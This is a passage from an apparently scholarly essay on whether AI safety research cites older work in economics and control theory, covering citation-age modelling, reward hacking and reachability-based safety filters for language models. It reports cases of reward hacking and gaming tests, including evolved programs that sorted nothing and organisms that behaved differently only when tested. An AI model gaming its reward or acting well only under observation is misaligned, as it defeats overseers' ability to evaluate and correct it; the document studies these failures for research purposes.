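$$\frac{\int_{10}^{\infty} e^{-ga}\,da}{\int_{0}^{\infty} e^{-ga}\,da} = e^{-10g}.$$

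The mean reference age is $1/g$.

| Growth rate per year | References over ten years old | Mean reference age |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 20 years |
| 10% | 37% | 10 years |
| 15% | 22% | 6.7 years |
| 20% | 14% | 5 years |

In this hypothetical example, no author is biased against old papers. Those in the field growing at 20% cite fewer of them because old papers make up a smaller share of what there is to read.

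The model fits NLP surprisingly well. Submissions to the field's main conference, ACL, rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, according to Nguyen and Eger, or about 18% a year. At that rate, the model predicts that 16% of references will be over ten years old. Singh and colleagues found 17.5% in 2021. Some of this agreement must be luck, since submissions to one conference are a rough guide to a whole literature and NLP has not always grown at that speed. In the model, a 30% share of older references, as in 2014, corresponds to growth of 12% a year, and a 17.5% share to growth of about 17%. If growth had sped up by that much and stayed at the higher rate long enough, the whole fall could have happened without any author becoming less willing to read old work.

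But the same reference lists could come from authors who do neglect old work. Suppose the chance of citing a given paper falls at a rate $d$ for each year of its age. The share of older references becomes $e^{-10(g+d)}$. Growth of 17% with no preference for new work then gives the same share as growth of 10% with a preference of 7%. Reference lists determine only the sum of the two rates, so separating them requires knowing how fast the literature grew.

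In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle and colleagues tried to adjust for growth in the number of papers by dividing each field's mean reference age by the logarithm of its number of papers. NLP's decline was then 10.4% instead of 12.8%, and they concluded that growth does not directly drive the trend. The adjustment doesn't work, because dividing by a growing number makes a decline steeper. Their decline became gentler, so their count of NLP papers may have fallen, or the two percentages may measure different things. They describe the 12.8% in one place as a fall in the share of older references and in another as a fall in mean age.

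They also note that NLP's mean reference age is only weakly correlated with its number of papers (0.19). But in the model, reference age depends on how fast a field is growing, not on its size. A field that grew steadily from 100 papers a year to 10,000 would have the same mean reference age throughout, so we would expect a weak correlation even if growth explained everything.

Their stronger argument is that older references have also become less common in fields that have had no boom like AI's. In linguistics, for example, the share is down 4.6% from its peak. Nguyen and Eger found no such general decline outside computer science, but they looked only at arXiv papers, most of them in quantitative subjects. Something besides growth may well be making older references less common, but the evidence so far doesn't show how much of NLP's much larger fall it explains.

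Even if growth in the number of papers explains why cited work is getting newer, that growth can still do harm. An author choosing from five times as many papers is more likely to miss an old one that would have changed the project. Nguyen and Eger call the trend a natural response to a fast-moving field, and sometimes the older work is obsolete. They give the example of NLP's evaluation metrics from the early 2000s, which were replaced by much better ones in the late 2010s.

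### What carries over to AI safety

Safety papers probably share NLP's preference for recent work, since they study the same models and appear at the same conferences. The size of that preference in NLP can't be assumed for safety papers, because safety research has grown much faster. Silva's yearly count of safety papers grew at a continuously compounded rate of about 73% a year between 2020 and 2025. If safety authors chose references at random from a literature that had always grown at that rate, fewer than one reference in a thousand would be over ten years old. A falling share of older references in safety papers would therefore be very weak evidence that their authors had become less interested in old work.

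The NLP studies also describe a different kind of omission from the one critics see in safety research. NLP has an archive going back to 1965, and when NLP researchers cite less old work, they are partly dropping their own field's outdated methods. Safety research has hardly any work that old. Its critics accuse safety researchers of never having read the economists and control engineers, and the decline in NLP citations to older work since 2014 can't show whether that is true. The closed groups of co-authors that Roytburg and Miller found in safety and ethics can't show it either, because people can read economists without writing papers with them.

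Looking at one source field at a time keeps the growth of AI safety from distorting the result. Suppose the control theory literature has been growing at 5% a year, so that about 61% of it is over ten years old. If only 20% of the control papers that safety authors cite are that old, the growth of safety research can't be the reason, because it didn't change the age of the control literature. Safety authors must be choosing the newer control papers, perhaps because those are the ones that discuss machine learning. This test would show whether safety authors who cite a source field also cite its older work, but it would miss those who never cite the field.

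Anyone measuring whether AI safety papers cite older work from other fields should check a sample of the reference lists by hand. Nguyen and Eger found that Semantic Scholar sometimes omits references or assigns them to the wrong paper, and that these errors seem to be worse for older publications. The newest lists are also less reliable evidence of what people read, because language models may have chosen some of the references. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports that language models tend to choose older references than human authors do.

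## Reward hacking: earlier work in economics and evolutionary computation

Reward hacking is a good topic for a first look at what individual safety papers cite, because two of the source fields had described the problem long before safety researchers gave it that name. Economists and management researchers had studied employees who do whatever earns the bonus. Researchers in evolutionary computation had watched their programs find loopholes in the scoring rules.

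Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) recount a well-known AI case in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and the boat spun in circles around the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

Steven Kerr, a management professor, described the human version of reward hacking in 1975 in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. For example, he wrote that universities hope for good teaching but promote people mainly for their publications. He argued that managers who dislike how their staff behave should first check what behavior they are rewarding.

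In the same year Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made a related point about monetary policy. Central banks had tried to steer the economy using stable statistical relationships, such as the one between interest rates and the amount of money people held. Goodhart observed that such relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The more familiar wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

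Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled the problem mathematically in 1991. An employer (the principal) hires a worker (the agent) to do several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. A bonus for the measurable tasks makes the agent work harder on them but draws effort away from the rest. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer does better with a weak bonus or a flat wage. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another.

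Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between tasks $a$ and $b$, and the employer's value is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$. An even split gives $\sqrt{5} + \sqrt{5} = 4.47$. If the employer can measure only $a$ and bases pay on it, an agent who cares only about pay puts all 10 units into $a$. The value is then $\sqrt{10} = 3.16$, which is 29% less than with an even split.

Most people care a little about the unpaid part of their job. If an agent maximises $k\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, where $a$ is effort on the paid part, $b$ is effort on the unpaid part, and $k$ rises with the bonus, the agent does best to spend $k^2$ units of effort on the paid part for every unit on the unpaid part.

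| Weight on the measured task ($k$) | Effort on $a$ | Effort on $b$ | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bonus) | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Agent cares only about the bonus | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Any bonus does harm here because total effort is fixed, but in real jobs people on a flat wage may work less. An agent who splits $T$ units of effort evenly between the two tasks produces $\sqrt{2T}$, which is more than 3.16 whenever $T$ is above 5. The employer would therefore still prefer an agent who works slightly more than half as hard but divides the effort evenly.

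The same numbers illustrate Goodhart's law. Among agents who split their effort evenly, value is $2\sqrt{a}$, so $a$ predicts it perfectly. An employer who saw $a = 10$ would expect a value of 6.32. Once pay depends on $a$, it no longer indicates value, even though it is measured as accurately as before. An agent can deliver $a = 10$ and $b = 0$, which gives the employer half the expected value.

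### Programs that exploited the scoring rule

In evolutionary computation, a fitness function scores each candidate solution, and the algorithm produces the next generation from those with the best scores. Selection therefore favours any candidate that scores well, whether or not the programmer would have wanted it.

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and several dozen colleagues collected stories about this in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which they posted in 2018. Three of them are close to what safety researchers now call reward hacking:

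- In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and selected the ones that moved fastest. Some grew into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over.
- Researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. One "repaired" program always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.
- Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system ran each mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that stopped copying themselves under test conditions and multiplied quickly everywhere else.

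The third story resembles a current worry about AI systems, which is that a model might behave well only while someone is testing it.

Economics and evolutionary computation are relevant to different kinds of reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, separates four:

- exploiting errors in a learned reward model;
- gaming the tests;
- manipulating the software environment in which a program runs;
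- neglecting qualities that nobody measures.

Holmström and Milgrom's model explains the fourth. The empty list is a case of gaming the tests. So are some of the cases that the survey takes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models exploited tests they could see. A paper on tampering with a timer may therefore owe much to evolutionary computation and nothing to economics.

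Many of the stories from evolutionary computation had no original paper to cite. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers often treated such results as bugs to fix and passed them on by word of mouth. A safety researcher writing in 2016 could have cited Sims (1994), but would have had to hear about some of the other cases in conversation. Lehman and colleagues' collection appeared in 2018, so a count of pre-2015 references would exclude it, even though some of the events it describes took place in the 1990s.

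### A hand count of three reference lists

Many later safety papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), so it is a natural place to start tracing citations. The table compares its discussion of reward hacking with two papers from 2026, whose lead authors are different people named Wang. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI systems. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the design of a reward as a game between the designer and a language model. The counts include each cited work once and, for *Concrete Problems*, cover only the works cited in the part on reward hacking.

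| | *Concrete Problems*, reward hacking | Wang and Huang | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 26 | 21 | 58 |
| Published before 2015 | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| At least ten years old when cited | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Of these: economics | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Of these: evolutionary computation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Of these: control theory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Of these: statistics | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Of these: other | 2 | 3 | 0 |
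| Median reference age (years) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean reference age (years) | 5.4 | 18.2 | 6.7 |

The table is only an illustration and can't show that citation of economics rose between 2016 and 2026. Both 2026 papers were written to apply ideas from economics, so they probably cite far more of it than most papers on reward hacking do.

Experimental papers may look quite different. *SimHack* (2026), on predicting reward hacking before training begins, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) both cite *Concrete Problems*, which is now ten years old. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* also cites two older papers on methods rather than reward hacking, one from 2011 on comparing states in decision problems and one from 2013 on clustering data.

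*Concrete Problems* (Amodei et al.) cites work from both economics and evolutionary computation, the fields that critics say safety researchers overlooked. Of its five references that were at least ten years old, one was Goodhart and two were papers on evolved electronic circuits, from 1997 and 2002. One of the circuits was supposed to keep time but evolved into a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

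"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites neither Kerr nor Holmström and Milgrom. The gap is clearest in its discussion of robots that receive an imperfect measure of success, such as one that closes its eyes because it earns reward for seeing no mess. This is close to Kerr's subject, but the only reference there is to a 1998 paper on planning under uncertainty.

The paper's section on distributional shift cites much more economics, though the paper leaves out economists' theory of incentives. The section gives seven references for statistical methods from econometrics, six of them dated between 1949 and 1994. Amodei and colleagues explain how these methods work without a full model of the data, and say machine learning has yet to develop them because most of the progress took place in econometrics.

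One of those seven references is almost certainly a mistake. The paper's reference for an estimation method is *Networks and economic life*, a 1994 chapter by Walter Powell and Laurel Smith-Doerr in a handbook of economic sociology. James Powell, an econometrician, published a handbook chapter on estimation in the same year, and someone probably confused the two. A program that sorted references by title would count the sociology chapter as older economics.

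A paper can cite an original source but repeat someone else's version of it, as Amodei and colleagues do with Goodhart. They quote a sentence about a metric that "ceases to be a good metric" and cite Goodhart's text for it, but the wording is much closer to Strathern's. Goodhart wrote about statistical relationships that collapse when they are used for control, which is the more useful idea for explaining why a reward stops working.

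Reprints also make some ages too low. The Goodhart text is listed under 1984 but dates from 1975. Wang and colleagues cite a 1992 reprint of an article that Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published in 1983. The mean age of their references is well above the median because four works account for 261 of the 388 total years.

### A bridging paper on incomplete contracts

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, who works in law and economics, wrote their 2018 paper to introduce AI researchers to a neighbouring part of economics. Its starting point is the *complete contingent contract*, which would state what an agent earns for every action in every possible situation. In practice nobody can write one. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

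A reward function has similar gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield matched the reasons for them:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are wrong |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of everything that might happen | Neither can the designers |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | Better engineering costs too much |
| Courts can't verify some of the facts | Known methods can't teach some of the goals |
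| The parties plan to renegotiate later | The designers plan to revise the reward later |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so researchers should assume their reward will be wrong and design the best one they can on that assumption. Human contracts work despite their gaps because laws and customs fill those gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that could draw on human norms in a similar way.

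They also argue that the economists' analysis applies to AI systems. The stated reward nearly always differs from what the designers want, so the system and its designers end up pursuing different things. This answers the objection that an AI system may need no incentives because, unlike an employee, it pursues the goal its designers gave it rather than aims of its own.

### Following the bridging paper into later work

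The bridging paper appeared at a conference in 2019, so later authors usually give that year. LaCroix and Bengio (2020) rely on it heavily in *Learning from Learning Machines*. They name it six times in the section on what economics can teach AI researchers, and their list of reasons for incomplete contracts has the same six items as the bridging paper's table, in the same order. They argue that companies and AI systems both pursue a goal within limits, and that both respond better to broad principles than to exact rules.

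LaCroix and Bengio leave most of the economists' own work on this point to a footnote that begins "See also" and lists five sources. Two of the five, Grossman and Hart's 1986 article and a 1998 article by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston, also appear in the bridging paper's discussion of why contracts are incomplete. But LaCroix and Bengio also cite studies of contracts that don't appear in that discussion, so they had evidently read more widely.

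This is close to *second-hand citation*, which means citing a recent bridging paper instead of the original work it reports. LaCroix and Bengio do this for some claims but not throughout the paper. A program that only checked their reference list would find many older economics works but miss how much of the account came through one recent source.

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) may be a clearer case. Its discussion of incomplete contracts repeatedly cites one work that had already applied the idea to AI alignment, and this work is probably the bridging paper. It cites the work for the claim that complete contracts are infeasible for AI systems, and adds a second source for the claim that alignment would in theory require a complete contract.

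Lawyers have a convention for marking second-hand citations. A footnote in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) refers to Kolt, "citing" a 1976 article by Michael Jensen and William Meckling on conflicts between managers and owners, so the reader can see both the original article and the intermediate source. A machine-learning paper would have had to cite either Kolt alone, which would hide the economists' work, or Jensen and Meckling alone, which would suggest that the author had read their article even if the author had read only Kolt.

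Wang and colleagues cite the bridging paper and two original economics papers, Grossman and Hart's article and Holmström's 1979 article on agents whose actions nobody can observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the bridging paper in the same sentence as Holmström and Milgrom. Wang and Huang cite the economists directly and do not cite the bridging paper.

| Paper | Cites the bridging paper | Cites older economics directly |
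|---|---|---|
| LaCroix and Bengio | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and Huang | No | Yes |

None of these four papers cites only the bridging paper, so a count of references to original works would have picked up all of them. This is weak evidence that counting references can measure the use of older work, because authors who discuss economics at length are the most likely to look up the originals, while those who mention it in passing are more likely to cite whatever summary is at hand. The citations also don't show whether the bridging paper led anyone to read economists.

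Second-hand citation is often reasonable. Someone who wants to know why rewards resemble contracts will learn more from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield than from a 1979 article that never mentions computers. There may be no other source to cite for the previously unpublished stories in Lehman and colleagues' collection. But readers who rely on a summary risk learning only about the topics it covers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper is mainly about gaps in contracts, and a researcher who knew the economics of incentives only from its table of parallels would not learn that a stronger reward can make the outcome worse.

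### Where authors used the older results

Some papers only mention the older work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives the economics of incentives one sentence in its review of related work. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) opens with three examples of a measure that led to an unintended result: the evolved radio, the boat race, and universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective. The radio example shows readers that the problem is old and widespread, which may be its only purpose.

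The philosopher Travis LaCroix relies much more on the economic framework in his later paper, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026). He adopts the economists' distinction between conflicting aims and unequal information, and argues that an AI system with the right objective can still cause trouble if people can't see what it is doing. But he cites Kerr's article only in a footnote, with three other sources on relations between employers and employees.

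#### A model taken from economics

Wang and Huang make the fullest use of an older result. They suppose that an AI system divides limited effort among several qualities of its output and that its evaluators measure only some of them. Quality $i$ has true value $w_i$ and, if measured, earns reward $r_i$. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 says how far the reward drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the designers' real aims. The system then acts as if the qualities had these weights:

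- measured qualities: $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$
- unmeasured qualities: $(1-\lambda) w_i$

In the earlier example with two tasks, let both tasks have a true value of 1, let the reward for $a$ also be 1, and let $\lambda$ be one half. The weights are then 1 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, a ratio of 2, so the system spends 8 units on $a$ and 2 on $b$. The reward for $a$ matched its true value, but the system still neglected $b$ because nobody rewarded it.

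Wang and Huang prove that this happens whenever evaluators miss something of value, and they credit Holmström and Milgrom with the basic idea. They cite Milton Friedman's 1953 essay to support treating a system as if it were maximising something, and a 1967 article by Sydney Afriat for a way to test that assumption. Three of their six older economics references appear mainly as background on incentives and contracts.

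They say their contribution is a way to predict the direction of reward hacking before anyone deploys a system. Unlike an employer, a designer can often inspect the reward model and calculate how strongly it responds to each quality. They divide the system's weight on a quality by the quality's true value and call the result a distortion index. According to one of their corollaries, the system will put too much effort into any measured quality with an index above 1.

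That corollary is false as stated. One counterexample has three qualities, each with a true value of 1 and the same square-root returns as before. Evaluators measure the first two and reward them at 1.2 and 5, and $\lambda$ is again one half. With 12 units of effort, the ideal is to spend 4 on each quality.

| Quality | Distortion index | Ideal effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (measured) | 1.1 | 4 | 1.4 |
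| Second (measured) | 3.0 | 4 | 10.3 |
| Third (not measured) | 0.5 | 4 | 0.3 |

The first quality has an index above 1 but gets about a third of the effort it should, because so much goes to the second. Whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the others. This does not affect the main theorem, which comes from the older economics.

Wang and Huang also cite six older works of economics but omit a much closer paper from AI safety, which is the opposite of the gap critics describe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already published that paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, in 2021. It models a principal and an agent whose reward covers only some of what the principal values. It gives conditions under which endless optimisation drives the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low, and shows that letting the principal update the reward over time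 can help. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) cites both Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and the bridging paper.

Wang and Huang also name two kinds of reward hacking after Goodhart and the social scientist Donald Campbell without citing either. A count of references would miss both, as it would miss Bayes's theorem.

#### When the borrowed theory leaves out the problem

A paper can cite economists directly without using the part of their work that bears on reward hacking. In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) cite a good deal of economics, including a 1972 work by Leonid Hurwicz and a 2004 textbook on contracts. They propose to align an AI system by rewarding it according to a function of human utility, which assumes that somebody can calculate that utility. Holmström and Milgrom's model deals with an employer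 who can't measure everything of value, a difficulty that Zhang and colleagues' contract leaves out.

Wang and colleagues do something similar. They use an idea from a 1934 book by the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. In their paper, the leader chooses a reward, and the follower is a language model optimised for high reward, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. They say their approach is conceptually related to contract design but that they "do not explicitly use tools from this literature", and they leave the comparison to an appendix.

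Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designer uses those values as the reward, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%, and the user's average value is 1.23. Exaggerating the rewards to 0 and 3 raises the neutral share to 69% and the average to 1.69. They prove that, in general, the best reward gives the maximum to every answer above some threshold and nothing to any answer below it.

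Wang and colleagues' theory seems to contradict Holmström and Milgrom, who found that strong rewards can backfire. But the theory assumes the user's values are known and complete. This means no task goes unmeasured, so the designer can safely exaggerate the reward, up to a cap.

The older problem appeared again in their experiments. When they increased the strength of the reward in an existing method for steering a language model, the average reward rose. But GPT-4, the judge, rated the steered model's answers at least as good as the unsteered model's less than 40% of the time. Capping the reward tightly prevented this.

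The 1991 model predicts this pattern, in that a strong incentive raises what the designer measures and lowers what the designer leaves out. Wang and colleagues support the cap with a 2025 machine-learning paper and a proof that it keeps the AI model close to its original behaviour. They could also have cited Holmström and Milgrom, whose work gives another reason for the cap. It also suggests a question that Wang and colleagues leave open: how tight the cap should be when the reward misses a known part of what users want.

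It is less clear that the 1991 article would have helped Amodei and colleagues in 2016. They proposed ten remedies for reward hacking, including a cap on the reward, for which they gave no source. But the systems they had in mind learned mostly from scratch by trial and error. Such a system learns nothing if it receives the same reward whatever it does, while an employee on a flat wage may still do a decent job.

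Today's language models can already do useful work before this kind of training begins, so a model trained with a weaker reward is still useful. In this respect, they resemble Holmström and Milgrom's employee more than the robots of 2016 did, which gives authors writing about reward hacking now more reason to read the 1991 article.

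## Safety constraints: earlier work in control theory

Control engineers have long studied how to let a system act freely without letting it do something disastrous, a problem close to what *Concrete Problems* called safe exploration. One of their methods is to work out the set of states from which the system can still avoid danger, then override any action that would take it outside that set.

### Safe sets and overrides

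Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m.

| Distance when full braking begins | Result | Distance minus 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Stops 20 m short | 20 |
| 40 m | Stops just in time | 0 |
| 30 m | Hits the obstacle at 10 m/s | −10 |

If a car is 30 m from an obstacle and moving too fast to stop in time, it will still pass a test that checks only for collisions, because it hasn't hit anything yet. The *safe set* contains every state from which some course of action avoids failure from then on. For this car, those are the states with $d \geq v^2/10$, where $d$ is its distance from the obstacle and $v$ is its speed.

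The override, which engineers call a safety filter, lets the driver control the car inside the safe set and brakes at the set's edge. It must also allow for the time between checks. If a computer checks every half second, the car travels 10 m between checks, so the computer must brake if the obstacle is less than 50 m away at any check.

The general version uses a margin $\ell(s)$, which is negative when the state $s$ counts as a failure. The value of a starting state is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does its best to stay safe:

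$$V(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t),$$

where $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The safe set is every state where $V$ is zero or more. The last column of the table gives $V$ for the car.

Finding such sets is called reachability analysis because it involves working out which states can lead to failure. If another driver might do something foolish, the calculation becomes a game in which that driver does the worst thing possible. Rufus Isaacs studied games of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1954. Claire Tomlin and colleagues wrote about conflicts between aircraft in 1998, and Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Tomlin published a standard way of calculating the sets in 2005.

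The traditional methods calculate $V$ at every point on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a grid for the car's speed and distance has 10,000 points, but a grid for a system with six dimensions has a trillion. The internal state of a language model has thousands of dimensions, so anyone applying the idea there has to train a neural network to estimate $V$, which usually means giving up the guarantee that made the method attractive.

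Eitan Altman's 1999 book covers *constrained decision processes*, which set a looser requirement. The system maximizes its reward while keeping its expected harm within a limit. Suppose a chatbot can give a careful answer, worth 1 and harmless, or a bold answer, worth 2 but harmful 10% of the time. If the limit is 2% harm, the best policy is to give the bold answer 20% of the time, for an average value of 1.2. A safety filter that rejected any answer that might cause harm would never allow the bold one.

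One way to solve these problems is to penalize harm and adjust the weight of the penalty until the system meets the limit. Here the right weight is 10, which makes the bold answer worth 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 1, the same as the careful one.

### Three bridging papers

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, argue that AI researchers lack a mature way to analyse what happens between a system and its users over time. Most current methods train a model to give better answers or detect bad ones. But an answer that is harmless in itself can still lead to harm. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, the chatbot suggests a bowl, and the child later puts a metal one in the microwave.

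One paper proposes a safety filter for conversations and aims to build on existing filters "rather than reinvent a suitable mechanism". The filter plays a game against an imaginary user who does the worst thing the designers consider plausible. The paper also argues that control engineers have something to learn, since their models of human behaviour are often crude and too pessimistic.

Bajcsy and Fisac's evidence is a theorem, some worked examples and a few informal tests of GPT-4. Under the theorem, a conversation that starts in a state the filter correctly judges safe will stay out of the failure set whatever the user does within the assumed limits. But the failure set contains only the situations the AI system classifies as possible failures, so the guarantee doesn't cover putting metal in a microwave if the system doesn't classify that as dangerous. Bajcsy and Fisac expect that only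 statistical assurances will be possible for the foreseeable future.

*Out of Control* (June 2025) argues that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, without a formal framework for generalising or comparing results. It also argues that there is no agreed way to describe how safeguards at different levels, from computer chips to regulation, affect one another, and proposes a scheme with ten levels. The paper relies on argument and simplified mathematical models, and doesn't count what alignment papers cite.

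One of the models treats training as a linear system, in which a controller chooses each update to the AI model's weights and a safety score depends linearly on those weights. Control theory has an exact solution for such systems, but real language models aren't linear. The formula for the updates also has a mistake, because as printed it steers the weights towards zero instead of towards the intended target.

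Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues object in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (June 2025) that most safety methods suit only one kind of AI system. Control engineers define properties such as stability in general terms, then work out what they mean for each type of machine. Ullrich and colleagues want to do the same for AI and call their approach "data control".

One proposal from Ullrich and colleagues is for self-driving cars that predict what other road users will do. The car would compare its recent predictions with what happened and drive more cautiously when they differed. The researchers present all their proposals as concepts and leave building and testing them to future research.

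The three papers cite different parts of control theory. Bajcsy and Fisac cite the main reachability papers, including Isaacs, but not Altman. *Out of Control* mentions reachability analysis several times, but all 11 of its older control references are textbooks. Ullrich and colleagues list more than 250 references, including many control textbooks and papers on stability. They cite a 2012 paper on reachability, but only as an example of a method made for a specific system.

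### Language-model papers that use these methods

Two papers from 2025 apply reachability analysis to language models. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a filter for AI agents that act over many steps, such as driving a simulated car or shopping online. In one experiment, the filter advised a simulated driver, itself a language model, and the driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver followed only advice that sounded urgent, the failure rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%.

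They also tested a more conventional guardrail, which they trained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. Adding a recovery policy helped little because the guardrail often raised the alarm too late for recovery. It had the same weakness as a collision test that counts the car as safe at 30 m. The older theory explains why such a guardrail fails and what to train instead, so knowledge of control theory clearly changed the research here.

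Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat each word a model produces as a step towards or away from offensive text. Their filter adjusts the model's internal state when it predicts offensive text. With one small model, Qwen2-1.5B, the filter made 84.8% of previously offensive answers acceptable, compared with 33.4% for the better of two other methods. But the same classifier defined "offensive" for the filter and judged the results, so some of the gain may come from offensive text that the classifier wrongly passes.

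Karnik and Bansal also changed the borrowed idea. In the car example, $V$ depends on the best available action. They instead estimate what the language model will do if nobody intervenes. This is easier to learn but doesn't show whether an intervention could still work.

The table compares four of these papers, leaving out Ullrich and colleagues' much longer list. It counts robotics papers on safety as control theory.

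| Paper | References | Control works from before 2015 | Share | Dates of those works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bajcsy and Fisac | Over 110 | 15 | 13% | 1954–2014 |
| *Out of Control* | 59 | 11 | 19% | 1970–2013 |
| Pandya and colleagues | 93 | 8 | 9% | 1965–2014 |
| Karnik and Bansal | 30 | 1 | 3% | 2005 |

*Out of Control* has the highest share but cites none of the original reachability papers. Karnik and Bansal have the lowest share but use the theory much more. For the method in general, they cite a 2017 overview that Bansal co-wrote, so the citation is second-hand even though Bansal obviously knows the original papers. A ranking by share would therefore be a poor guide to which authors had engaged with control theory.

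Papers that use constrained decision processes cite different sources when they introduce the idea. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) cites Altman's 1999 book. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also cites Altman, but with the date 2021, probably from a reissue. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) cites papers from 2017 and 2022 at this point, and *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) cites papers from 2019 and 2021. Going by the printed dates, only one of the four credits a work from before 2015 for the idea.

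Other researchers build safety filters from *control barrier functions*, which are positive inside the safe region and fall to zero at its edge. The filter lets the function's value decrease only slowly as it nears zero. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, explains that such a filter makes the smallest change to a command that keeps the system safe.

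Nobody can write down the boundary of the safe region for a language model, so *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns it from internal states labelled safe or unsafe. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, point out that existing filters let a model come arbitrarily close to producing toxic text. They add a fixed margin to prevent this and test it in simulations on a small model.

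Citations of work on barrier functions could soon create a false trend. One of the sources Pandya and colleagues cite for these functions is a 2016 article by Aaron Ames and colleagues, which turned ten this year and so now counts as older work, as *Concrete Problems* does.

### New authors or new habits

Most of the people citing the reachability papers already worked on reachability. Bajcsy and Fisac are roboticists and control engineers at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, and they supervised the work by Pandya and colleagues. Bansal is at Stanford's Safe and Intelligent Autonomy Lab. Bajcsy and Fisac have both written papers with Tomlin, who is an author of four of the 15 older works in their list.

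Ullrich and colleagues are also specialists in control, robotics and vehicles, and published in a transport journal. *Out of Control* is a partial exception because its author, Elija Perrier, works at a centre for quantum software.

If more control engineers start writing about AI safety, the average safety paper will cite more control theory, even if researchers already in the field read no more of it than before. That would weaken the complaint that the AI safety literature ignores control theory, but not the complaint that established safety researchers do. Testing the second complaint requires following the same authors over time, and none of these papers provides that evidence.

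Neither reachability paper from 2025 cites Bajcsy and Fisac's bridging paper from 2024. Pandya and colleagues' filter has the same three parts as Bajcsy and Fisac's, and the two papers share two authors, so the earlier paper almost certainly influenced the later one. A citation search would therefore miss the clearest case of the earlier paper's influence.

### Other meanings of "control"

Searching reference lists for the word "control" is not a reliable way to find citations of control theory, because the word has other meanings in AI safety. "AI control" usually means safeguards designed to work even if an AI system deliberately tries to get around them, such as having a more trusted model check its work. Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* uses "the problem of control" in its subtitle to mean the problem of keeping people in charge of very capable machines.

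*Out of Control* cites 13 works with "control" in the title, but three of them are about AI control. Searching titles for the word would therefore overstate the paper's control-theory references by 30%, leaving aside one control textbook that the search would miss.

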